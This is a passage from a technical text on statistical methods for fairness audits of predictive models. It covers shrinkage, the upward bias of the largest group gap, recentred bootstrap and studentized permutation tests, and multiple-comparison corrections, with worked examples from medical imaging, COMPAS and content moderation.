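1. Fit a statistical model of how the scores depend on the outcome, the demographic attributes and other facts about each person.
2. Check the model against data held out from the fit. If it predicts a group's scores worse than a simple curve fitted to that group alone, revise it or go back to the group's own estimate.
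3. Simulate many scores for each group from the fitted model.
4. Compute AUC, the false positive rate or another measure from the simulated scores.

Miller and colleagues tried several such models on samples from the simulated heart data and the diabetes admissions. In each of six versions of the heart data, at least one model had a smaller average error than estimates from each group's data alone. The gains were largest for small groups. But when the scores depended on an interaction between race and age, a model that left it out gave much larger errors for AUC than no pooling. The check in step 2 detected this.

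Miller and colleagues found that their intervals covered the true value slightly less often than intended, while Herlihy and colleagues found that the coverage of model-based metrics was well below the intended level, with larger errors than the other pooling methods. Part of the difference may be because the version Herlihy and colleagues tested had no separate term for each combination of race, age and gender, so it could not represent a group that differed from the pattern in the other groups.

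Pooling is least reliable for a group unlike the others, which is often the group an audit most needs to find. In the shrinkage example, group B's 95% interval would be 0.65 to 0.82. If its true sensitivity is 0.625, intervals calculated this way would contain that value only about 12% of the time, and pooling would raise the typical error from 0.077 to 0.11. For a group whose true sensitivity equals the average, pooling would lower the typical error from 0.065 to 0.024. Herlihy and colleagues report coverage averaged over all groups, which can be accurate even if coverage is very poor for one of them.

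Structured regression had the same effect in their analysis of five speech recognition systems. Black men had the highest word error rate and white women the lowest, and the method moved both estimates towards the middle. The effect was stronger when the analysis counted the 105 speakers instead of their 4,282 recordings, because the groups were then smaller.

The groups' estimates depend on one another, as they do with a retrained model, so an auditor should calculate the gap within each bootstrap resample or simulated draw. Publishing the pooled estimate next to the group's own is also sensible, because a large difference between them may mean that the group is unusual or only that it has little data.

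### Minimum group sizes

Many audits avoid these difficulties by leaving out small groups or merging them into a category such as "other". According to Choi and colleagues, some education studies include only groups with at least ten students. One study they cite as using that minimum had 831 white students and four Native American students. It concluded that its models showed no particular bias against any population, but that minimum would have excluded the Native American students from the comparison.

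Minimum group sizes mostly exclude people who belong to more than one minority. Herlihy and colleagues describe an evaluation set of 5,000 patients that included 2,689 women and 620 women over 80, but only six Hispanic women over 80. A minimum of ten would remove eight of the 32 groups, and a minimum of 25 would remove nearly half. Tang and colleagues set their minimum at eight when they examined women whom COMPAS labelled high-risk. This removed Hispanic women in all three age bands and Native American women in two.

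A minimum total size doesn't guarantee reliable results for the groups that meet it. If one person in ten has the outcome, a group of ten has about one case from which to estimate sensitivity. Requiring ten cases is better, but at a sensitivity near 0.80, ten cases can reliably reveal only gaps of about 0.35 or more. Merging groups can also hide a gap completely. If a score flags six of ten cases in one group and all ten in another, the merged group has a sensitivity of 0.80, the same as the hospital's group A.

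Pooling keeps every group in the audit but may understate how different a group is. An audit can also list each group's number of cases, own interval and detectable gap, even if the interval is wide or the gap is large. If only one of the six Hispanic women over 80 was readmitted, readers could then see that the audit had almost no information about how well the score worked for these women.

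## The largest gap among several groups

An audit that covers four racial groups or eight age bands often reports a single gap, the best group's value minus the worst group's. Fairlearn's difference function returns this number. Sampling noise makes the gap positive even when every group has the same true performance, so an auditor can't treat it like a gap between two groups chosen in advance.

### Why equal groups show a gap

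Suppose a hospital's score has a true sensitivity of 0.80 in each of four groups, and a sample contains 40 people with the outcome from each group. The score might flag 30, 33, 31 and 35 of them. The observed sensitivities would be 0.75, 0.825, 0.775 and 0.875, and the largest observed gap would be 0.125, although the true gap is zero.

That result is typical. Each group's sensitivity has a standard error of 0.063, and the range of four independent values from a normal distribution averages 2.06 standard deviations, so the expected largest gap is 0.13. If an auditor chooses two groups with equal true sensitivity in advance, the signed gap between them is negative as often as positive and averages zero. The largest gap is always the highest estimate minus the lowest, so the order of subtraction depends on the data and the errors no longer cancel.

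The bias remains when the groups really differ. The highest observed value is at least as high as the observed value of the truly best group, and it is higher whenever another group scores better by chance. It therefore exceeds the best group's true value on average. For the same reason, the lowest observed value is too low on average.

Adding a group can widen the range but never narrow it, and smaller groups have larger standard errors. The table gives the approximate largest gap to expect when every group has a true sensitivity of 0.80.

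| Number of groups | 40 cases in each | 10 cases in each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

Splitting a data set more finely increases both the number of groups and their standard errors. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) simulated this by dividing 5,000 people into 5 to 150 equal groups. All six measures of disparity it examined, including the largest gap and the variance between groups, were too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore seem less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands even if its true performance varied equally across both.

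Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe a related mistake in an earlier draft of *AgentFairBench*. Their benchmark gives an AI model the same job application, loan request or medical case under names that suggest six combinations of race and gender. They compared the range of the six scores with the difference between two runs on identical input, found a ratio of about 2.4, and took it as evidence of substantial disparity. But the range of six values averages 2.53 standard deviations and the difference between two values averages 1.13, so the ratio would be about 2.25 even with no disparity.

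### Why a percentile interval cannot serve as a test

The 95% percentile bootstrap interval for the largest gap almost never contains zero. Every replicate is the highest group value minus the lowest, so it equals zero only if all the groups tie exactly. In the example with four groups of 40, that happens in fewer than one replicate in a thousand. The interval there runs from 0.05 to a little over 0.3, so an auditor who tested for a disparity by checking whether the interval contains zero would wrongly conclude that one exists.

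Resampling also makes the bias worse. The observed sensitivities already vary around the true ones, and the bootstrap replicates vary around the observed ones by about as much again. Over repeated studies of four equal groups, where the true gap is zero, the observed gap averages 0.13 and the gap in the replicates averages about 0.18.

### A corrected measure of variation

Lum and colleagues recommend measuring the variance between groups, because its bias has a simple formula. On average, the variance of the observed values equals the variance of the true values plus the average squared standard error. Subtracting the second part gives the corrected estimate for $K$ groups:

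$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_g(\hat\theta_g - \bar\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_g SE_g^2$$

The observed variance between groups minus the average squared standard error estimates the variance of true performance between groups. The square root of this difference estimates $\tau$, the standard deviation that shrinkage requires. If the difference is negative, the analyst sets it to zero. In the example, the observed variance is 0.0031 and the average squared standard error is 0.0038, so the estimate is zero.

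Bootstrapping this estimate requires a second correction, since each replicate contains two layers of noise. For a proportion, the variance to subtract for each group in a replicate is

$$\frac{2\,\theta^*_g(1-\theta^*_g)}{n_g} - \frac{\theta^*_g(1-\theta^*_g)}{n_g^2}$$

which is almost twice the usual one. In their 2022 simulations, Lum and colleagues divided 5,000 people into 100 groups and checked how often 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance. The table gives the results for groups of equal size.

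| Method | All groups equal | Groups differ |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0% | 15.4% |
| Corrected once | 0% | 67.6% |
| Corrected twice | 99.7% | 94.9% |

They also applied the method to a model that predicts high incomes from US census data. The uncorrected intervals indicated that sensitivity varied between racial groups and between age bands. The twice-corrected intervals included zero for both race and age.

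The corrected variance suits an audit of many groups, where there are too many comparisons to read individually. It does not identify which groups differ, and the estimate is very imprecise with only four or five groups.

### The recentred bootstrap test

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, keep the largest gap but compare it with the gap that chance alone would produce. Their test runs as follows:

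1. Compute each group's value $\hat\theta_g$ on the full sample, and take the largest gap, $\hat\Delta$.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of patients and compute each group's value $\theta^*_g$ again.
3. Subtract the group's full-sample value from its replicate. The remainder, $\theta^*_g - \hat\theta_g$, is sampling noise centred near zero, whatever the group's true performance.
4. Take the largest remainder minus the smallest:

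$$\Delta^\circ = \max_g(\theta^*_g - \hat\theta_g) - \min_g(\theta^*_g - \hat\theta_g)$$

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for $R$ replicates. The average of the $\Delta^\circ$ values is the largest gap expected by chance.
6. Compute the p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of replicates with } \Delta^\circ \ge \hat\Delta}{1 + R}$$

In the four-group example, one resample might contain 32, 32, 29 and 34 flagged people, which gives sensitivities of 0.80, 0.80, 0.725 and 0.85. Subtracting each group's observed sensitivity leaves 0.05, −0.025, −0.05 and −0.025, so $\Delta^\circ$ is 0.10. Over many resamples, more than half of the $\Delta^\circ$ values are at least as large as the observed 0.125, so the p-value is above 0.5.

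A gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds the critical value, the 95th percentile of $\Delta^\circ$, which is about 0.23 here. For two such groups chosen in advance, the critical value would be 0.18.

The same percentile, 0.23, also gives an interval for every pairwise gap. The error in any pair's gap cannot exceed the range of all the groups' errors, so if the auditor uses intervals that extend 0.23 above and below each estimated gap, every interval will contain the true gap in about 95% of studies. The interval for the most extreme pair is −0.10 to 0.35, and it remains valid even though the auditor chose that pair after seeing the data.

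A very small group can prevent a test of the largest gap from detecting a clear difference between large groups. Suppose two groups of 300 cases have sensitivities of 0.80 and 0.68, a gap of 3.4 standard errors. A third group has eight cases, six of them flagged. Its sensitivity of 0.75 leaves the largest gap at 0.12, but its noise raises the critical value to about 0.3, so the test does not detect the difference. The study by Lotfinia and colleagues required only 20 labelled images per group, including at least one with the finding and one without it, so this problem could have weakened some of their comparisons.

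### Race gaps in chest X-ray models

Lotfinia and colleagues tested 133 models on public collections of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal images. The 117 chest X-ray models paired each of nine encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, with each of 13 findings such as pneumonia. Each model was a logistic regression on an encoder's output and used one threshold for all patients, set to detect 80% of positive images in a separate validation set. The researchers held the models and thresholds fixed while they resampled patients 1,000 times, keeping all of each patient's images together.

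Two US data sets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, record race, and each comes from one hospital. The table gives medians across the 117 models. The last column gives the number of gaps that were significant after a correction for the number of models.

| Data set and measure | Largest race gap | Expected by chance | Significant models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, AUC | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0 |
| MIMIC-CXR, false positive rate | 0.118 | 0.038 | 107 |
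| CheXpert, AUC | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0 |
| CheXpert, false positive rate | 0.059 | 0.029 | 54 |

Chance explains most of the 0.060 gap between racial groups in how well the typical MIMIC-CXR model ranks patients, so the first column alone is not good evidence that the model is noticeably worse for one group. The gap in false positive rates is three times what chance would produce and amounts to about 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding.

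The AUC results do not show that the groups are equal. The median critical value was 0.082 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.065 in CheXpert. For a MIMIC-CXR model with the median gap and critical value, the interval for the most extreme pair would be about −0.02 to 0.14, so the true gap could be large enough to matter. Lotfinia and colleagues report the critical values for this reason and recommend equivalence tests in larger samples.

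They also checked the test's power by shuffling race among patients and then adding random noise to the scores of the smallest group. When the noise was large enough to produce a median AUC gap of 0.078, the test detected it 64% of the time, before any correction for multiple tests. At a median gap of 0.042, it did so only 25% of the time.

A higher false positive rate doesn't necessarily mean a model serves a group worse. In MIMIC-CXR, the group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, compared with about 29 expected if the two orderings were unrelated. This pattern arises when one group's scores are lower overall, which makes the shared threshold stricter for that group. Sensitivity gaps were not significant in either hospital, perhaps because fewer images have a given finding than lack it.

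Combining data from several hospitals changed the AUC result, and 40 of the 117 models had a significant race gap across all test patients. The racial mix differed between hospitals, and every Hispanic or Latino test patient came from MIMIC-CXR, so some of the race gap could be a gap between hospitals. The combined data also have more statistical power, but that alone probably doesn't explain the change, because no model was significant when Lotfinia and colleagues used both sets of patients but averaged the gaps within the two hospitals.

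A percentile interval can exclude zero even when a test finds no significant gap. One model in the combined analysis had an AUC gap of 0.041 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), with a percentile interval of 0.017 to 0.112, but the corrected p-value from the recentred test was 0.544.

### False alarms when the test counts images

To check the false alarm rate, Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the recorded race among patients 100 times, so that any remaining gap was due to chance. They tested models built on two of the encoders in two ways, by resampling patients and by treating every image as independent. The table gives the share of tests with a p-value below 0.05, which should be 5%.

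| Measure | Resampling patients | Counting images |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 6.2% | 13.3% |
| Sensitivity | 6.5% | 20.7% |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 52.0% |

The MIMIC-CXR test set has about four images per patient, so noise estimates based on the number of images are too low. For the 117 chest X-ray models, the false positive rate gap expected by chance was typically 2.1 times as large when the researchers resampled patients rather than images. For AUC, the ratio was only 1.18.

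Lotfinia and colleagues also reanalysed nine published studies of medical imaging models. Most studies don't release individual scores, so the researchers simulated each group's value from its size, assuming all groups had the same true performance, and compared the reported gap with the simulated ones. Of 34 gaps in AUC, one was significant with a standard variance formula and none with a more cautious one. Of 49 gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate, 36 were significant.

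This reanalysis is weaker evidence than the main study. Twenty of the 34 AUC gaps come from ten versions of one model tested on the same patients, so they are not 20 independent results. Lotfinia and colleagues also could not resample patients from the published data. For the chest X-ray studies, they widened the simulated gaps by the ratios from their own models, and 16 of 21 gaps in error rates remained significant.

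### Shuffling the group labels

A permutation test estimates the effect of chance by shuffling group labels instead of resampling people:

1. Compute the gap between the groups.
2. Shuffle the labels among the people, keeping each group's size the same, and compute the gap again.
3. Repeat step 2 a few thousand times.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffled gaps at least as large as the observed one.

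If patients have several records, the analyst must shuffle labels between patients, not records.

The plain permutation test has exactly the right false alarm rate if the groups are alike in every respect, including how common the outcome is and how the scores are distributed. An auditor usually wants to test only whether performance is equal in groups that may differ in other ways, and the test can then give too many false alarms.

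*Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the problem with two simulated groups of 200 people each. The outcome occurred in 80% of group A and 20% of group B, and the classifier was right 90% of the time for everyone, so true sensitivity was the same in both groups. About 160 people in group A and 40 in group B had the outcome, which gave the sensitivity gap a standard error of 0.053. Shuffling the group labels puts about 100 such people in each group, which lowers the standard error to 0.042. A 5% test based on the shuffled gaps has a cut-off of 0.083, or only 1.57 true standard errors. The gap should exceed that by chance about 12% of the time, and the false alarm rate in the simulation was 12.2%.

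The remedy is to studentize the gap, as in the studentized bootstrap. The analyst divides the observed gap by its standard error and each shuffled gap by a standard error computed from the shuffled data.

In large samples, this ratio follows the same bell curve whether or not the groups differ in size, spread or outcome rate, so the observed ratio can fairly be compared with the shuffled ones. Studentizing lowered the false alarm rate in the simulation to 4.9%.

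Chung and Romano (2013) give the general theory in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*. When the test compares two averages, the plain version is reliable in large samples only if the groups have equal spread or equal size. The studentized version is reliable in large samples without either condition, and its false alarm rate is still exact when the groups have the same distribution. *Randomization Inference* (2024) illustrates this with US earnings data, adjusted so that men and women had the same average but different spreads. In samples of 100 people, the plain test found a difference too often, while the studentized test had roughly the right false alarm rate.

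For sensitivity, the auditor can use a simpler method and shuffle group labels only among people with the outcome, so each group keeps its number of cases. With two groups, this amounts to Fisher's exact test. Shuffling this way is not enough for AUC, because two groups can have the same AUC even if one has higher scores throughout, and shuffling would mix the two sets of scores. The auditor therefore still needs to studentize an AUC gap, using DeLong's formula for the standard error.

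DiCiccio and colleagues also tested the basic bootstrap, which is essentially the same as the recentred test when there are only two groups. It gave false alarms 10.8% of the time. In their simulation, group B had about four missed cases on average, too few for the bootstrap to work well. Lotfinia and colleagues found much better error rates with thousands of patients, so the recentred test seems safe for large groups but not for small ones.

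Studentizing extends to several groups. One statistic adds up each group's squared distance from the overall average, in standard errors:

$$T = \sum_g \frac{(\hat\theta_g - \bar\theta)^2}{SE_g^2}$$

Here $\bar\theta$ is an average that weights each group by $1/SE_g^2$. For the four equal groups, $T$ is 2.6 and the large-sample p-value is 0.46. For the two groups of 300 and the group of eight, $T$ is 11.4 and the p-value is 0.003, so the test now detects the difference despite the small group. But $T$ is undefined if the score flags everyone or no one in a group, because the standard error is then zero. In that case, the auditor can shuffle labels among the cases and use an unstudentized statistic.

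### Testing only the most extreme pair

An auditor might look at all the groups, pick the best and the worst, and run an ordinary two-group test on that pair. The test is valid only if the auditor chose the pair without looking at the results. When four groups of the same size truly perform equally well, this procedure gives a false alarm about 20% of the time instead of 5%, and with ten groups about 63% of the time. Choosing subgroups this way is a form of what Sutariya and Petersen call HARKing, "hypothesizing after the results are known".

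Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, avoided this problem in an audit of content moderation. They rebuilt a published classifier that flags TikTok videos harmful to children, and compared its errors on clips in Vietnamese, in English and in no language the software could identify. The classifier flagged 14 of 142 harmless clips in Vietnamese, 4 of 46 in English and 2 of 12 in the third group. The largest gap in false positive rates was 8 percentage points, between the third group and English.

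They ran Fisher's exact test on all three pairs for both false positives and false negatives, six tests in total, and adjusted the p-values with Holm's method. None was significant. The 8-point gap had a p-value of 0.59 even before adjustment. The test had only about 11% power to detect a gap of that size. For 80% power, the third group's false positive rate would have had to reach 45% to 50%. The audit therefore provides little evidence about whether the classifier treats the groups equally.

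Another valid approach is to select groups on one part of the data and test them on the rest. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) uses half the data to rank groups by their average error and the other half to test for a difference along that ranking. An auditor could choose the pair with the largest gap in the same way. With four groups of 40 cases each, testing on only half of each group gives a cut-off of 0.25 for the gap, compared with 0.23 for the recentred test on all the data. With ten such groups, splitting would have the lower cut-off, because the recentred cut-off would be about 0.28, but the first half of the data might identify the wrong pair.

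An auditor can also fix the comparisons before seeing any results. Sutariya and Petersen compare each subgroup with people who differ from it on every attribute that defines it, using studentized permutation tests with Holm's correction. This requires one test per subgroup instead of one per pair. But it compares women under 25, for example, only with men aged 25 or over, and leaves out younger men and older women. Comparing each subgroup with everyone outside it requires no more tests and uses all the data.

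## Bonferroni and other corrections for many groups and outcomes

The hospital's gap between groups A and B has a p-value of 0.03, but this comparison is one of 20 in the audit. A test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time when the true gap is zero. If all 20 true gaps are zero and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

A family of tests is a set of comparisons that share one limit on errors. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family.

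### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest way to limit the family-wise error rate to $\alpha$, usually 5%, is to divide $\alpha$ by the number of comparisons $m$. A comparison is then significant only if its p-value is at most $\alpha/m$. The auditor computes each confidence interval at the level $1-\alpha/m$ instead of $1-\alpha$. The method is named after the Italian mathematician Carlo Emilio Bonferroni, although *Etymologia* (2015), a note on the term's history, credits the correction to Olive Jean Dunn.

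The proof takes one line. Suppose $m_0$ of the $m$ true gaps are zero, and let $F_i$ be the event that the test of the $i$th of these gives a false positive. Then

$$P(F_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } F_{m_0}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{m_0} P(F_i) \le m_0\,\frac{\alpha}{m} \le \alpha$$

The first step is the union bound. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, because the sum counts any overlap between the events more than once. This holds however the tests depend on one another, so the correction works for overlapping groups and related outcomes. The same argument shows that all $m$ intervals contain their true values in at least 95% of studies, if each interval has its nominal coverage.

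For the hospital, the p-value cut-off falls to 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the interval's multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.02. The interval becomes 0.175 ± 3.02 × 0.080, or −0.067 to 0.417, which includes zero, so the finding is no longer significant. The p-values of 0.012 from the pooled formula and 0.024 from Fisher's exact test also exceed the new cut-off.

The choice of method affects the limits more at this higher confidence level. Newcombe's interval with 3.02 in place of 1.96 runs from −0.028 to 0.416, so its lower limit is four percentage points above that of the textbook interval. At the 95% level, the two lower limits were less than two points apart.

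The correction also lowers power. For an 80% chance of a significant result, a true gap must now be 3.02 + 0.84 = 3.86 standard errors instead of 2.8, which raises the hospital's minimum detectable gap from 0.22 to 0.31. To keep the original power, the hospital would need

$$\left(\frac{3.02+0.84}{1.96+0.84}\right)^2 \approx 1.9$$

times as many people. The cost rises slowly after that, to 2.4 times as many for 100 comparisons. Without more people, the chance of detecting a true gap of 0.22 falls from 80% to 41%.

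### Holm's method and the false discovery rate

In 1979 the Swedish statistician Sture Holm published a method with the same guarantee that is never stricter than Bonferroni. It works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, the next with $\alpha/(m-2)$, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its cut-off. Only the comparisons before it are significant.

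Despite its looser cut-offs, Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at or below $\alpha$. Any comparisons declared significant before the first false positive are real gaps, so when it occurs, all $m_0$ comparisons with no true gap are still in the list and the cut-off is at most $\alpha/m_0$. By the union bound, the chance that any of those $m_0$ p-values falls below $\alpha/m_0$ is at most $\alpha$.

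Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a different target in 1995. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the comparisons declared significant, where an audit that declares none counts as zero. Their procedure is:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $k$th p-value with $k\alpha/m$.
3. Find the largest $k$ for which the p-value is at or below its cut-off. That comparison and all those with smaller p-values are significant.

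The table applies the three methods to six comparisons.

| p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.026 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.610 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Five of the six p-values are below 0.05. After correction, one comparison is significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. The third-smallest p-value, 0.026, is above its own Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off, but it is still significant because the fourth-smallest is below its cut-off.

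A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over the whole list and over repeated audits. A comparison that only just passes the cut-off has a higher than 5% chance of being a false positive. Whether a gap counts as significant can also depend on how clear the other gaps are. If the auditor had left out the comparisons with p-values of 0.002 and 0.009, Benjamini–Hochberg would have found nothing significant among the other four.

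Neither method would be likely to help the hospital. With 20 comparisons, the gap between A and B would be significant under Holm only if all 19 others were too. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, it would be significant only if at least 11 others were.

The guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg holds if the tests are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli showed in 2001 that dividing $\alpha$ by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$ preserves the guarantee under any other dependence, but for 20 comparisons that means dividing by 3.6. In 2005 they proposed matching confidence intervals. An auditor who selects $k$ of $m$ comparisons with Benjamini–Hochberg computes each interval at the level $1 - k\alpha/m$, which is 96.7% for the four above. On average, at most 5% of the reported intervals then miss their true values.

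### Bootstrapping the largest deviation

Bonferroni's cut-off depends only on the number of comparisons. If two comparisons nearly duplicate each other, their errors mostly happen together, and the union bound counts them twice. A bootstrap can measure this overlap:

1. Compute every gap $\hat\Delta_g$ and its standard error $SE_g$.
2. Draw one bootstrap sample of people and recompute every gap in it.
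3. For each comparison, compute $|\Delta^*_g - \hat\Delta_g| / SE_g$, the distance between the replicate and the observed gap in standard errors.
4. Record only the largest of these distances.
5. Repeat a few thousand times, and let $c$ be the 95th percentile of the recorded values.
6. Report $\hat\Delta_g \pm c\,SE_g$ for every comparison.

In about 95% of studies, every estimated gap is within $c$ standard errors of its true value, so all the intervals contain the true gaps at once. For example, an auditor might compare three overlapping groups with the rest of the patients.

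| Group | Gap | Standard error | Gap in one resample | Distance in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| Over 65 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Women over 65 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 1.5 |

This resample contributes 1.5. If $c$ is 2.35, the intervals are −0.01 to 0.13 for women, 0.01 to 0.19 for people over 65, and 0.03 to 0.31 for women over 65. Bonferroni's multiplier for three comparisons is 2.39, so the bootstrap intervals are only slightly narrower here.

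The saving grows with the correlation between comparisons. The table gives the multiplier for 20 comparisons when every pair has the same correlation.

| Correlation | Multiplier | Interval for the hospital's gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.02 | −0.066 to 0.416 |
| 0.5 | 2.91 | −0.058 to 0.408 |
| 0.9 | 2.48 | −0.023 to 0.373 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 0.018 to 0.332 |

Only strong correlations make much difference. If two groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ people with the outcome share $n_{12}$ of them, their sensitivities have a correlation of about $n_{12}/\sqrt{n_1 n_2}$. A group must make up 81% of a larger group for their correlation to reach 0.9. Sensitivities at neighbouring thresholds reach 0.9 more easily. If a score flags 65% of cases at one threshold and 60% at a slightly higher one, the two sensitivities have a correlation of 0.90 because almost the same patients are flagged at both.

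When two separate groups the size of B are each compared with A, the two gaps have a correlation of 0.08, because A contributes 8% of each gap's variance. Bonferroni is therefore close to the best available cut-off for simultaneous intervals when an audit compares small, separate groups with a large majority.

The benefit is clearer when one question is analyzed repeatedly. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* simulated 48 ways of testing a medical association that did not exist. At least one of the 48 gave a false positive in 70% of data sets of 100 people and 76% of data sets of 3,000. With 48 independent tests, the rate would have been 91%. The minP method, which compares the smallest p-value with the smallest p-values that chance produces, kept the rate at 5%. Bonferroni was stricter than necessary and kept it below 5%.

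### Auditing many groups at once

A very small group can inflate $c$, much as it can dominate the test of the largest gap, because its standard error may be badly estimated or zero. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) limit this problem with a version for large collections of overlapping groups. They recommend estimating the spread of individual results from the whole data set, not from each group, and they change the scaling for groups below a chosen share of the data, such as 1%.

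Above that share, a group's margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of its size, as usual. Below it, the margin grows much faster as the group gets smaller. The margin for a group with 0.5% of the data is four times as wide as for a group with 1%, whereas the ordinary formula would make it 1.4 times as wide. The smallest groups get very wide bounds, but they no longer widen the bounds for other groups. In one example, the method bounded a model's performance on 1,275 overlapping ranges of a variable at the same time.

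The guarantee is for large samples. In the 2023 simulations, 90% bounds all held at once in 81% to 87% of data sets with 100 or 200 people, and in 87% to 91% of those with 800 to 1,600. At the small sample sizes, bounds that should fail together 10% of the time therefore failed up to 19% of the time, though Cherian and Candès call the shortfall minimal.

In "Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing", Cherian and Candès use different error rates for two tasks. To certify that a group's gap is within a tolerance, they control the family-wise error rate, because a false certificate could hide a real problem. To flag groups whose gap exceeds a tolerance, they use Benjamini–Hochberg, because they consider a false flag less serious. They proved that the flagging procedure controls the false discovery rate in large samples if the groups don't overlap, or if they do overlap but each person's result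 is a yes or no. The proof assumes that the auditor knows the reference value in advance. In simulations on US census data that sometimes broke this assumption, the false discovery rate stayed well below the 10% limit.

Cherian and Candès then audited COMPAS on 58 groups formed from race, sex and age, and looked for false positive rates at least five percentage points above the average. With a false discovery rate of 10%, they flagged younger African-American defendants and nearly every group under 25. They also flagged women, women under 25, and Caucasian women under 25 for lower positive predictive values. The procedure counts these as three discoveries, but each group contains the next, so all three may reflect one problem.

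In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) replaced the bootstrap with empirical likelihood, the reweighting method they later adapted to test a tolerance. The weights must match a candidate gap for every group at once. With $m$ groups, the measure of how uneven the weights are follows a chi-squared distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom in large samples, so the auditor can test all the groups together without resampling. To find which groups differ, the auditor computes a p-value for each one and applies Benjamini–Hochberg.

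In their simulations, the joint 95% region contained all the true values 93.7% to 95.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% to 93.3% for the bootstrap. The comparison gives little evidence about small groups, because the smallest data sets had 2,000 people in at most ten equal groups (at least 200 people each), and the bootstrap was Cherian and Candès's first version, without the scaling they recommend. A simplified form of empirical likelihood was more than a thousand times faster than the bootstrap with 4,000 people in ten groups, but its coverage fell to 91% with 2,000 people in ten groups.

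Their certification rule is harder to defend because it certifies a model as fair whenever the test finds no significant disparity, which makes certification most likely when the audit has the least data. By the same reasoning, the hospital could certify its score because the corrected interval of −0.067 to 0.417 includes zero. Cherian and Candès's rule requires evidence that the gap is within the tolerance, which the hospital could not provide for any tolerance below 0.4.

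### Which comparisons belong in the family

Before applying any of these methods, the auditor has to decide which comparisons to correct for together. Suppose the hospital's 20 comparisons come from five minority groups, each compared with group A on two measures at two thresholds. Whether group B's gap in sensitivity is statistically significant depends on how many of the 20 comparisons share the error limit.

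| Family | Comparisons | Cut-off for p | Interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| This comparison alone | 1 | 0.05 | 0.018 to 0.332 |
| Group B, both measures, one threshold | 2 | 0.025 | −0.004 to 0.354 |
| All groups, sensitivity, one threshold | 5 | 0.01 | −0.031 to 0.381 |
| All groups, both measures, one threshold | 10 | 0.005 | −0.049 to 0.399 |
| Everything in the audit | 20 | 0.0025 | −0.067 to 0.417 |
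| The same audit for three models | 60 | 0.0008 | −0.092 to 0.442 |

The gap is significant only if it is treated as a single comparison, with no correction for others. An auditor who wants a particular verdict could probably find a family of comparisons that supports it, so auditors have to choose the family before they see the results.

A sensible rule is to put comparisons in the same family if they inform the same claim or decision. If the hospital will announce that its score works worse for some group whenever any of the 20 comparisons is significant, a single false positive can make the announcement wrong, so all 20 belong in one family. If it decides separately whether to replace each of three models, each model can have its own family. Comparisons that the auditor ran but didn't report still count, including those at thresholds the auditor tried and abandoned.

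The auditor doesn't have to divide the 5% equally, because the union bound holds for any separate levels that add up to 5%. If the hospital had a reason to worry about group B's sensitivity, it could have assigned 3% to that comparison and split the remaining 2% among the other 19. The p-value of 0.029 would then have been significant. This is legitimate if a dated plan records the split, but not if the auditor chooses it after seeing the results.

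Some comparisons cannot reach a corrected cut-off, whatever the result. *High-dimensional randomization-based inference capitalizing on classical design and modern computing* compares the smallest p-value that an exact test can produce in a small experiment with the Bonferroni cut-off. An auditor can do the same for small groups. If a group has three cases and the score misses all three, Fisher's test against the hospital's group A gives a p-value of 0.009. This is the worst possible result, so the group can never reach the cut-off of 0.0025. With four cases, all missed, the p-value would be 0.002. The auditor can leave the group of three out of the tests and divide 5% among fewer comparisons, as long as the decision depends on counts and not on results. The group's interval should still appear in the report.

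### What to compare each group with

The number of comparisons also depends on the comparison group. The table gives this number and the Bonferroni multiplier for an audit with 6 groups and for one with 32 groups, as in the hospital readmission study by Herlihy and colleagues.

| Comparison | 6 groups | Multiplier | 32 groups | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 15 | 2.94 | 496 | 3.89 |
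| Each group with one reference group | 5 | 2.58 | 31 | 3.15 |
| Each group with everyone else | 6 | 2.64 | 32 | 3.16 |

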